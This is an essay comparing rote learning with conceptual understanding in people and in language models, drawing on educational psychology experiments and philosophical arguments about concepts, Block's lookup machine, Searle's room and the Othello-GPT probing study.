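# Learning Concepts and Learning by Rote: People, Machines and What Current AI Models Acquire

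## Rote learning, concepts and how language models learn

Rote learning means memorising material by repetition, without connecting it to the reasons or relations behind it. Learning with understanding means learning material through its structure and its links to what the learner already knows. For example, two pupils may both know that the area of a trapezium, a four-sided figure with two parallel sides, is half the height times the sum of the parallel sides. One can only recite the formula, while the other can also derive it by turning a second copy of the trapezium upside down and fitting it against the first. The two copies make a parallelogram whose base is the sum of the parallel sides, so each trapezium has half the parallelogram's area. If an examiner asks for the area of a trapezium with parallel sides of 4 and 10 centimetres and a height of 7 centimetres, both pupils will answer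 49 square centimetres.

The examiner might do better to ask how many logs are in a stack with ten in the bottom row, one fewer in each row above, and four in the top row. The pupil who knows why the formula works can imagine a second stack upside down beside the first. Together they make seven rows of fourteen, or 98 logs, so one stack has 49. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what one learned in one setting to a problem in a different one. The pupil who only recites has no reason to connect logs with trapeziums, but might still notice the shape, try the numbers and be right by luck.

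David Ausubel warned in *Educational Psychology* (1968) that a pupil who can define a concept may only be repeating a memorized definition, so test questions should at least use different words and a different context from the lesson. Even that may not be enough, because pupils with long experience of examinations also memorize reasons, examples and ways of recognizing the standard problems. Ausubel advised asking questions that are unfamiliar in form and force pupils to transform what they know as much as possible. He also cautioned that solving a new problem takes perseverance, flexibility and some cunning, so a pupil who fails may still have understood the principle. One way around this is to give the pupil a further passage to learn that nobody could master without having understood the previous one.

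### What separates the two kinds of learning

Ausubel, an American psychologist, distinguished rote learning from learning with understanding by how new material attaches to what the learner already knows. He called this existing knowledge cognitive structure, which Ausubel and Fitzgerald (1961), in *Meaningful Learning and Retention*, defined as the organization, stability and clarity of a person's knowledge in a field. In learning with understanding, which he and many other psychologists call meaningful learning, the learner anchors the new idea to ideas already in that structure. The link has to be nonarbitrary, meaning that there is a sensible reason for it, and substantive, meaning that it holds however the idea is worded. Students who understand that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees will see no change in meaning if "a straight angle" replaces "180 degrees".

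In rote learning, the link is arbitrary and verbatim. One of Ausubel's examples is a list of paired adjectives. The learner can't work out one word from the other, and a synonym counts as a wrong answer. The learner stores each pair separately from everything else.

The same material can be learned by rote or with understanding. *The Theory Underlying Concept Maps and How to Construct Them* (Novak and Cañas, 2006) lists three conditions for learning with understanding: the material must be clear and relatable to prior knowledge, the learner must have the relevant prior knowledge, and the learner must choose to connect the two. A pupil who does not make that choice can learn a geometry theorem as a string of words, even if they know what every word means. The teaching method does not determine the kind of learning either. Ausubel argued that being told something is not the same as learning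 it by rote. One pupil can connect an idea the teacher merely states to what they already know, while another can follow the steps of a laboratory experiment like a recipe and understand nothing. So learning mostly from finished text does not by itself make a language model's learning rote.

According to Ausubel, material learned by rote stays isolated from what people already know, so they soon forget it unless they rehearse it heavily, and similar material easily interferes with it. Experiments on pupils lend this a good deal of support. People also lose the details of material they understand, because the details gradually merge with the general idea that anchors them until the learner can no longer separate them. Novak and Cañas point out that pupils who have absorbed the content into what they already knew may therefore do worse on a test that demands exact wording.

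The trapezium is also a fairly favourable example, because the whole formula follows from one idea. The psychologist Jerome Bruner claimed in 1960 that pupils can safely forget most particulars as long as they can reconstruct them from general concepts or formulas. Ausubel and Fitzgerald objected that little school knowledge works like this. Most new material extends or modifies what a pupil knows but does not follow from it, so the pupil cannot reconstruct a forgotten detail. Being able to reconstruct an answer is good evidence of understanding, but it would be a mistake to demand it everywhere.

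Rote learning and learning with understanding are best seen as two ends of a scale. Novak (2013) writes in *Meaningful Learning Is the Foundation for Creativity* that Ausubel treated them as separate in his 1963 and 1968 books. Ausubel accepted the scale later, after Novak's group had argued that learners differ by degree in how much relevant knowledge they have and how much effort they make to connect new ideas to it. The 1968 book already shows signs of a scale. Learning that *garçon* means "boy" is less arbitrary than learning a pair of unrelated adjectives, because the new word attaches to an idea the learner already has, and Ausubel classed it as a primitive form of meaningful learning. *A continuum of learning*, a qualitative study of organic chemistry students, also describes positions between the two ends.

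### What a concept is

The ideas that new material attaches to are largely concepts. A concept is a mental or internal representation that groups different cases as instances of one thing and supports inference about new cases. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognize an unfamiliar species as a bird and guess that it hatched from an egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which is relatively uncontroversial. The view that they are representations is standard, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but it has opponents. In *Ausubel's meaningful learning re-visited*, Bryce and Blown (2023) draw on newer memory research to argue that Ausubel treated remembering too much like fetching stable items from a store, and they see value in treating concepts as abilities or skills. Philosophers disagree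 about what someone must be able to do to count as having a concept.

Psychologists have four main theories of what a concept contains, and "bird" shows how they differ.

The oldest theory of concepts, the classical theory, identifies a concept with a definition, a set of conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does. Suppose that the conditions for "bird" are feathers, wings and a beak. Margolis and Laurence describe a person classifying an animal by breaking the concept into these components and checking whether each applies. To learn the concept, the person assembles it from components they already have. The theory has trouble explaining why people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, and classify it faster, when both meet the definition equally.

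Prototype theory starts from that finding. It treats a concept as a summary of typical features, some weighted more heavily than others. For birds, these are feathers, wings, a beak, flying, singing and nesting in trees, and an animal is a bird if it matches enough of them. The robin matches nearly all of them and the penguin fewer, which explains the difference in speed. A lifelike mechanical robin would also match many of them, but people who know it is mechanical do not call it a bird.

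Exemplar theory does without the summary. A person remembers particular birds, such as the sparrow on the windowsill and the ostrich at the zoo, and compares a new animal with those memories. This makes it hard to draw a simple contrast between storing examples and having a concept, because on this theory the concept is a store of examples together with a good sense of similarity. It differs from rote learning because the stored birds also help with birds that the person has never seen.

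According to the remaining account, which psychologists call the theory theory, a concept is part of a small theory about its subject. Having the concept of a bird means knowing something about why birds are as they are, for example that they come from other birds, that wings and light bones make flight possible, and that penguins use their wings to swim. Someone with such a theory can explain why a robin that has lost its feathers is still a bird and why a mechanical robin is not. Of the four accounts, this one is closest to what teachers usually mean by understanding.

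Lists of the theories vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* lists five. It groups prototypes and exemplars together and adds, among others, an atomistic view, on which a concept like "bird" has no internal structure. A single theory does not have to fit every concept, since "even number" has an exact definition but "game" does not seem to have one.

### How a language model learns

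A language model is a neural network, a system of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. It then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

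Training sets the parameters. Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "Penguins are birds that cannot fly", and that the network has received everything up to "cannot". The training program looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that really comes next, "fly", and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln *p*

The loss is about 1.61 if *p* is 0.2, about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and zero if the prediction is certain and correct. The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers of large models run this procedure over trillions of tokens. Afterwards they usually train the model further on examples of good answers, and with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve. This further training also makes small changes to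 the parameters.

The training data is the text that the program uses to adjust the parameters. Developers hold some material back as test data to find out whether a model can do more than reproduce its training data. Generalization is correct performance on cases outside the training data. Memorization is information that a model keeps about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern explains.

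No one teaches the model a concept at any point in this procedure. The training data may well include a dictionary definition of "bird", but the training program treats it as text to predict, like any other. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so two sets of parameters that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one contains something like a concept of a bird and the other contains a huge collection of phrases.

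A language model may still contain concepts, even though nobody gives it any. Nobody gives a small child the concept of a chair either. On Ausubel's account, the child abstracts it from many chance encounters with chairs of different sizes, shapes and colours. Training may well produce an internal representation of birds, because one could lower the loss on thousands of different sentences. Finding out whether it does requires examining the finished network, since the training method doesn't settle the question.

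### Stored answers, surface regularities and concepts

A model can reach a right answer in three ways. It may have stored the answer. It may rely on a surface regularity, a pattern in the wording or the data that happens to accompany right answers. Researchers call this a shortcut when it works on familiar data but fails when the data change. Finally, the model may have a concept, and so represent what makes the answer right.

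Two-digit addition shows how easily memorized answers, a partial method and an understanding of addition can be mistaken for one another. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and 1,980 of them can be added without carrying, as in 23 + 45. Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,500 of these easy sums and keeps the other 480 as a test. A network that has only memorized answers gets every training sum right but fails the test. A network that adds each column separately and drops anything it should carry gets all 480 right, and so does a network that has learned addition. These last two networks give different answers only on the 6,120 sums that need carrying, where the column method is always wrong. For example, it gives 75 for 47 + 38.

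The stored answers failed here only because the developer kept the test sums out of the training data. If the test questions had been in the training data, all three networks would have scored full marks. Keeping them out is harder to guarantee when a model is trained on much of the public internet. A real model could also combine the three approaches, for example by storing the multiplication tables, using a shortcut for word problems and having a sound concept of an even number.

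A person who answers several hundred varied questions correctly has probably not learned all the answers by heart because, as Ausubel observed, people can take in only short stretches of arbitrary material and soon forget it. He contrasted people with computers, which hold enormous numbers of separate items and do not forget them. A language model does not file away separate items as those computers do, but it can store far more text than any pupil, so many right answers are weaker evidence of understanding than they would be from a person. A buyer who sees only a score of 480 out of 480 cannot tell whether the network adds or merely fills in columns. If the buyer's own accounts are full of sums that need carrying, a network that adds will get all of those right, while one that fills in columns will get none.

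## Learning by rote and learning with understanding in people

Psychologists have compared the two kinds of learning since the early 1900s. They usually teach one group a task by drill and another with an explanation, check that both can do it, and then change the task. *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a research review by the US National Research Council, reports that the groups often perform similarly on the first test but differ on the second. The results mostly favour explanation, though by less than the best-known experiments suggest.

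### Explanation against drill

Charles Judd, an American psychologist, described one of the earliest of these experiments in 1908. He and a colleague, Scholckow, had boys of about eleven throw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims straight at where the target appears to be will miss. One group heard an explanation of this bending, called refraction, and the other only practised. Both did about equally well. The experimenters then reduced the water to 4 inches, which brings the target's apparent position closer to its real one, so the aim the boys had learned was now wrong. Those who had only practised kept making large errors, while those who had heard the explanation soon adjusted.

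Judd did not report how many boys took part, how they scored or exactly what the explanation was. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 boys, using air guns and water that was first 6 inches deep and then 2. Boys with no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots to find the right aim at 6 inches and 6.0 at 2 inches. Boys who read the fuller of two explanations needed 7.7 and 4.6, a saving of about 1.4 shots at each depth. Only the saving at 2 inches was hard to attribute to chance. These results modestly support Judd's view that theory helps, but they do not reproduce his famous finding that theory made no difference until the water level changed.

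Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, compared two ways of teaching pupils to find the area of a parallelogram. Some pupils learned by rote to draw a perpendicular and apply a formula. Others saw that a triangle cut from one end fits onto the other end to make a rectangle, whose area they already knew how to find. Both groups could do ordinary parallelograms. According to the National Research Council's account, only the pupils who had seen the rearrangement could find the areas of unfamiliar figures or tell which figures the method would not work on. The pupils taught by rote said, "We haven't had that yet." Wertheimer drew largely on classroom visits and conversations with individual children, so his work is better evidence of what the difference looks like than of how large or common it is.

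George Katona's card tricks, from *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940), are a cleaner test. The performer deals the top card face up, moves the next card to the bottom of the pack, and repeats this until all the cards are on the table. The colours must alternate, starting with red. With eight cards, the starting order is red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black. Some learners memorized orders like this one. Others learned to work them out by writing a row of blanks and following the deal, filling one blank, skipping the next, and returning to the start for the blanks that remained. With six cards, the right order is red, black, black, black, red, red. Knowing the eight-card order doesn't help anyone guess this one, but the method of blanks gives it in a few seconds.

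Hilgard, Irvine and Whipple repeated Katona's experiment in 1953 with better controls. Pupils who memorized the orders learned the first tricks faster than pupils who learned the method, and remembered them about as well the next day. The pupils who had learned the method did better on new tricks. These results do not support Ausubel's claim that people soon forget what they learn by rote, although a one-day delay is a weak test of it.

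### How drill narrows what people try

Practice can also make people worse at a changed task. Abraham Luchins showed this in the 1940s with problems about water jars. The solver must measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known sizes and an unlimited supply. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Luchins gave people five problems in a row that this method solves.

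A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The drilled method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. In figures the National Research Council takes from Luchins's later work, 72% of the children and 74% of the adults who had done the drill used the long method on problems like this, compared with 1% of the children and none of the adults who had not done it.

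The long method is inefficient here but still gives the right amount. Luchins also included a problem where it fails. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and the only solution is 28 − 3. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested 81 university students on both kinds of problem after they had done between zero and forty drill problems. Luchins was wrong to think that the amount of drill made no difference beyond the first problem. Of the students with no drill, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it, compared with 7% of those who had done forty drill problems. On the problem that only the short method solves, 95% of the undrilled students succeeded, compared with 43% of the most heavily drilled. Each group had only about a dozen students,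 but the overall decline was large. Students also became faster at the long method with practice. Those who did forty drill problems took about 18 seconds on the last one, while those who did only one took 32 seconds on it.

A person can understand a subject and still answer a question about it out of habit. These students could all subtract 3 from 28, so it would be wrong to conclude that they lacked a concept. Practice had made one method come to mind so readily that many of them did not look for another.

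### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

The learners described so far who failed had practised a procedure without learning why it works. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in children whose skill was practical and flexible. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, they tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

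The researchers sent people to the stalls to pose as customers. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the potatoes came to 16 rupees and the onions to 21, add these to get 37, and give 163 in change. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children got each transaction right by the second try, most of them in their heads. Yet only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit when the problem was set out as it is in school, and only 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Most had been in school long enough to have been taught both.

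The market children had not simply memorized their prices. The customers deliberately asked for unusual quantities, and when the researchers gave children in Delhi imaginary sales to work out, 88% were still right after the price changed. The figure was 69% when a second item was added at another price, and 61% when the goods were also priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. Many children split hard sums into easier ones, such as 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. This uses the base-ten structure of numbers, as school methods do. But the children did poorly when a sum looked like a school exercise. Banerjee and colleagues think they fell back on school procedures they had never mastered. Their results did not improve with encouragement, small payments or hints to picture an abstract sum as a sale.

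The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% of them could do the written division, compared with 15% of the market children. But in a later round, only 10% of the schoolchildren could give the right change when they ran a pretend stall with a time limit and no paper. The researchers also read both groups a story about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. Without paper, 36% of the market children and 1% of the schoolchildren could say on the first try how much money he had left.

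The two groups' skills overlapped more than the study's title suggests. With paper and no time limit, the schoolchildren got 96% of the imaginary market sums right, so they could see which arithmetic a sale required. But their methods were too slow to use at a stall. Some worked out 24 × 8 by adding up eight 24s, or by counting tally marks. The market children could also do some abstract sums. In the last round, they answered 45% of spoken subtraction and division problems correctly, against 59% for the schoolchildren. The groups also differed in ways that the researchers did not control, and the schoolchildren in Delhi had on average completed a full grade more of school. Still, the market children knew something about how numbers work and did not use it in a setting where it applied, so failure to transfer is poor evidence that someone has learned by rote.

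### Passing tests without the concept

People can also do well on a test without understanding the concept it is meant to measure. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old in a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked through its booklets alone and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. Benny had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

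Erlwanger learned from talking to Benny that he turned fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom one and then putting in a decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He also got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and was not troubled that such different fractions came out the same. To add decimals, he added the digits and then counted the decimal places in the two numbers, which gave him .3 + .4 = .07. Counting decimal places this way is correct for multiplication, and Benny correctly gave .35 for .7 × .5, so a test mostly about multiplying decimals would have shown nothing wrong.

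The marking helped Benny keep his rules. An aide compared his answers with a key that allowed only one form of each, so 2/4 was marked wrong if the key had 1/2. Benny knew that these were equal, and he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right too, in some form the key did not list. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit it. He called this "a wild goose chase", and he believed that fractions had a hundred different kinds of rules, invented by someone very clever. Erlwanger blamed the programme because it gave the teacher little reason to talk to a pupil who kept passing. Benny's case shows that a pupil can repeatedly meet a mastery standard with rules that make no sense, though a single case cannot show how many other pupils were like him.

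Physics teachers have found something similar in much larger numbers of students. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics that requires no calculation. Its wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold, for example that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. In one question, students compare the forces that a heavy lorry and a small car exert on each other in a collision. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students who can state the law answer that the lorry exerts the greater force.

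Extensive practice does not always lead to understanding. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students in Korea how many textbook physics problems they had solved. They reported between 300 and 2,900, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better than those who had solved fewer. The counts were the students' own estimates, which would weaken any measured relationship between practice and understanding. Nobody reported solving fewer than 300 problems, so the first few hundred may have taught them a good deal, but the next thousand seem to have added little.

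If a problem gives a force of 10 newtons and a mass of 2 kilograms and asks for the acceleration, a student can recall that force equals mass times acceleration, divide, and get 5 metres per second squared. The same student may believe that an object moving at a steady speed needs a steady push. This belief contradicts the formula, but the student can solve the problem without noticing.

### What memorization contributes

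Still, memorization is compatible with understanding, and skilled people have memorized a great deal. A chess master knows some 50,000 patterns of pieces, according to an estimate by William Chase and Herbert Simon that the National Research Council cites. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters can put back far more of the pieces than beginners can, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The patterns they have memorized are closely tied to how chess works, and each one brings to mind moves worth considering. It would be odd to call this rote learning, even though it takes years of repetition.

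Memory for arbitrary material can grow in the same way. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised repeating strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to more than seventy. He knew a lot about running and turned the digits into race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. In Ausubel's terms, he had anchored the digits to something he already knew. When he was given letters instead, he could again repeat only about seven.

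Number facts are the usual example in schools. A pupil who knows at once that 8 × 4 is 32 can concentrate on the rest of the problem, while the Delhi pupils who had to count tally marks often lost track. Several theories of skill hold that practice frees mental resources for reflection. Crooks and McNeil looked for this effect in the water-jar task, where one theory predicted that flexibility would fall at first and recover once the method became automatic. They found no recovery, but forty problems is very little practice compared with the years pupils spend on arithmetic.

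Skill and understanding may also build on each other. In 2001 Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali reported that children who started with a better grasp of decimal fractions gained more skill at placing them on a number line, and that children who gained more skill then improved more in their understanding. This may be partly because able children do well at both. Still, the finding fits the experience of most teachers, and it means that which to teach first matters less than it seems. Benny had plenty of practice with decimals, but because nobody asked him what he was doing, the practice mainly gave him confidence in his own rules.

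### The dispute over far transfer

If transfer is a sign of understanding, it matters how much transfer people normally manage. Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the old one, and far when the two are very different, as when someone uses a school subject outside school. They have argued about far transfer for more than a century.

Around 1900 many educators believed that studying Latin and mathematics strengthened the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901 by training people to estimate magnitudes such as lengths and areas. The benefit shrank quickly as the test material became less like the training material. Thorndike concluded that learning one thing helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. On this view, learning addition helps with multiplication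 because multiplying involves adding. His elements could include methods and general principles, so his theory is more compatible with Judd's result than later summaries sometimes suggest.

A well-known experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak shows why transfer is difficult even between problems with the same solution. Participants are asked how a doctor can destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Macmillan's *Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, reports that only 10% of people think of this unaided. The figure rises to 30% among people who have first read a story in which an army splits up and converges on a fortress, and to 75% among those who have read more than one such story or are given a hint to use the fortress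 story. Most people can evidently apply the idea once they know it is relevant, but have trouble noticing that it is.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in 1993 that results like the last figure should not count as transfer, because a person who uses a story at the experimenter's suggestion is following instructions. He thought significant transfer was rare without such prompts. More recent work on general training also suggests that transfer is rare. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on whether chess, music and memory training make people better at unrelated school subjects or at reasoning, and found that the benefits shrink towards zero in the better-designed studies.

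Defenders of transfer reply that many of the failures come from poor initial learning. Early studies of LOGO, a programming language for children, often found that teaching it did not improve pupils' problem solving. The National Research Council points out that many researchers had not checked whether the pupils had learned LOGO, and that when others did check, pupils often had not learned enough to transfer. David Klahr and Sharon Carver explicitly taught the steps of finding and fixing an error in a program, and told pupils that the same steps would help them correct written directions for other people. The share of correct directions rose from 33% to 55%. Detterman could fairly object that the pupils had been told what to do, but telling pupils where an idea applies is also a normal part of teaching it.

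The sceptics have the stronger case about general mental training. The evidence for transfer is stronger within a subject and with good teaching, although the gains are often moderate. Anyone who required far transfer as proof of understanding would have to conclude that most of the people in these experiments did not understand, including some who solved the tumour problem as soon as they got a hint.

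### Three signs of understanding

The studies rely on three signs of understanding: transfer, adjustment to changed conditions, and the pattern of a person's errors.

Success at transfer is strong evidence of understanding, as long as the problem is new to the person. Failure is much weaker evidence that someone doesn't understand, since they may only have missed the connection. A tester can check for this by giving a hint and asking again. Someone who understands the idea will often succeed the second time, but hearing that six cards work on the same principle won't help someone who has memorized the order of eight.

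Adjustment is a more modest test because the task stays recognizably the same and one condition changes so that the practised response goes wrong. Judd lowered the water, and Luchins chose jars that the long method could not solve. The person has to notice that something has changed, but does not have to spot a distant resemblance. Heavy practice makes the change harder to notice, even for people who understand the task well, so it is worth watching whether they recover after the first mistake.

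A tester can learn things from pupils' errors that their scores don't show. Wertheimer's rote pupils stopped when they met an unfamiliar figure, as one would expect of people who had learned a formula without understanding it. Benny always had an answer, and anyone who knew his rule could predict that he would write 3/10 as 1.3. Some researchers claim that people's misunderstandings of a concept are few and structured. If so, a short test can catch most of them by offering the typical mistakes as options, as the Force Concept Inventory does. The tester still has to know the subject well enough to judge the rule behind the answers, because Benny was as consistent as any pupil who understood fractions.

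## What it takes to have a concept

It is hard to say whether Benny, who kept passing his tests with rules that made no sense, had the concept of a fraction. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having a concept, and Benny would meet some and fail others. People blind from birth who talk about colours are a better test of these conditions, because few people would deny that they know what they are talking about.

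### Five conditions and a hard case

The most obvious condition for having a concept is being able to sort the things that fall under it from the things that don't. This condition shouldn't require people to use a particular sense. A woman blind from birth can't sort red tomatoes from green ones by looking, but she could do it with a device that speaks the names of colours, much as a chemist uses litmus paper to sort acids. Being able to sort isn't enough, though, because a vending machine can sort coins by size and weight without having a concept of money.

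The vending machine has no grasp of what follows from something being money. Many philosophers hold that having a concept means mastering its connections to other concepts, so that nobody has the concept of a bachelor without seeing that a bachelor must be an unmarried man. The blind speaker does well by this standard, since she knows that scarlet is a kind of red and that nothing can be red and green all over. But it is hard to say how many inferences a person has to get right. In 1979 Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the concept rules this out, yet we would naturally say that the patient is wrong about arthritis. Similarly, it seems fairer to say that Benny had false beliefs about fractions than that he had no beliefs about them.

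The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition on how concepts combine. As *The generality of particular thought* roughly states it, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G or H, and that *b* or *c* is F, for some reasonable range of subjects and predicates. Someone who can think that the penguin swims and that the robin sings must therefore be able to think that the robin swims, whether or not it does. A parrot that has learned the first two sentences can't produce the third. A thinker with concepts for 100 subjects and 100 predicates can combine these 200 concepts into 10,000 thoughts.

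The paper defends only a weaker version of the constraint. A strict version might deny concepts to an animal that can represent its rivals as dangerous but not its own young. But combining words is too easy a test, because a mail-merge program can put any name into any sentence. The thinker should also see what follows from the new combination, for example that a swimming robin gets wet, and keep track of which element fills which role (researchers call this binding). The blind speaker can do all this with "red".

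A concept also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. We could say that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse, or that the state represents "horse, or cow in the dark", in which case the animal is never wrong. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two ways of settling what counts as a mistake. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the use of the concept right or wrong. Others appeal to what evolution or learning selected the state to do. If the state developed because it helped the animal deal with horses, then its response to the cow is a mistake. Mollo and Millière argue that training a neural network is selection of this kind. The blind speaker would be wrong on either view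 if she said that grass is red.

The remaining condition is a connection to the thing itself. The blind speaker has this connection through other people, who have seen red and from whom she learned the word. Most people rely on others in this way for most things. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he shared a language with people who could. The blind speaker doesn't know what red looks like, but she can still have a concept of red, just as physicists have a concept of ultraviolet without knowing what it looks like.

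### A machine with all the answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would defeat an attempt to check these conditions just by asking questions. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a tester types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the tester answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to what anyone can type in an hour.

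Block's machine answers everything sensibly, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability.

Block concludes that a system could reply sensibly to any question and still not be intelligent, because it also matters how the system produces its replies. By the same reasoning, no set of right answers can strictly prove that a system has concepts. Block's argument rules out only one way of producing answers, so it doesn't imply that an intelligent system must work as people do. He imagines Martians who make films and write for our journals but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

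It also leaves behaviour as good evidence in practice. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't hurt Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and needs only a machine that is logically possible. But a tester who faces a real computer knows that it can't hold such a table. If it keeps giving sensible answers to new questions, it must be doing something other than looking them all up. The tester should worry more about a hybrid that Block mentions almost in passing, with a much smaller table and a bag of conversational tricks, which would only have to do as well as an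 ordinary, easily bored person.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) raise a related worry about giving models tests designed for people. Such a test relies on what psychologists know about how people pass it, and a model may pass it in another way. GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories in which a character believes something false. But language models' performance dropped sharply when another researcher made small changes to similar stories that still called for the same inference. Millière and Buckner add that failures can mislead too. Linguists usually attribute people's slips to limits of memory or attention rather than a lack of ability, and a model's errors may not always show a lack of ability either.

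### The argument from text-only training

John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 is more sweeping. An English speaker sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. To people outside he seems to know Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following rules about symbols, however sophisticated the rules, never amounts to understanding them, whereas Block objected only to a particular kind of rule book. A common reply, which Freeborn (2026) discusses in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and would still understand nothing.

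Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They argue that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of a language) cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages so well that it can take one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

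Put as an argument about concepts, this has four premises:

1. To have a concept, a system must connect it with the things it is about.
2. Text contains only words and their relations to one another.
3. A system cannot work out the connection to things from the words alone.
4. Language models learn only from text.

If all four are true, language models have no concepts.

The requirement that a concept be connected to things in the world looks weakest for abstract concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the view of Piantadosi and Hill that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, and a pupil needs to know about division to understand primes, which text can explain. The view is less convincing for "red" or "sour". A learner could know how all the colour words relate to one another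 and still not know which one describes a ripe tomato.

Describing text as only words is also misleading, since people wrote it about things they had dealings with. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit the reference of words from the people who wrote their training data, just as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having encountered either. A critic can reply that people who pick up a name intend to use it as others do, and whether a model intends anything is as controversial as whether it has concepts.

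Experiments can partly settle whether a system can work out, from symbols alone, the hidden situation that produced them, and one well-known result shows that it can. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They never gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but they could read the state of each square from its activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When they changed its internal record of a disc, its next moves became legal for the changed board.

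Beckmann and Queloz rightly warn against reading too much into this result. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves fully determine the position, while the world that ordinary text describes is open-ended and noisy. A follower of Searle could add that the model's internal grid is about Othello only because people have decided which symbol stands for which square. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training on symbols can only yield patterns in the symbols.

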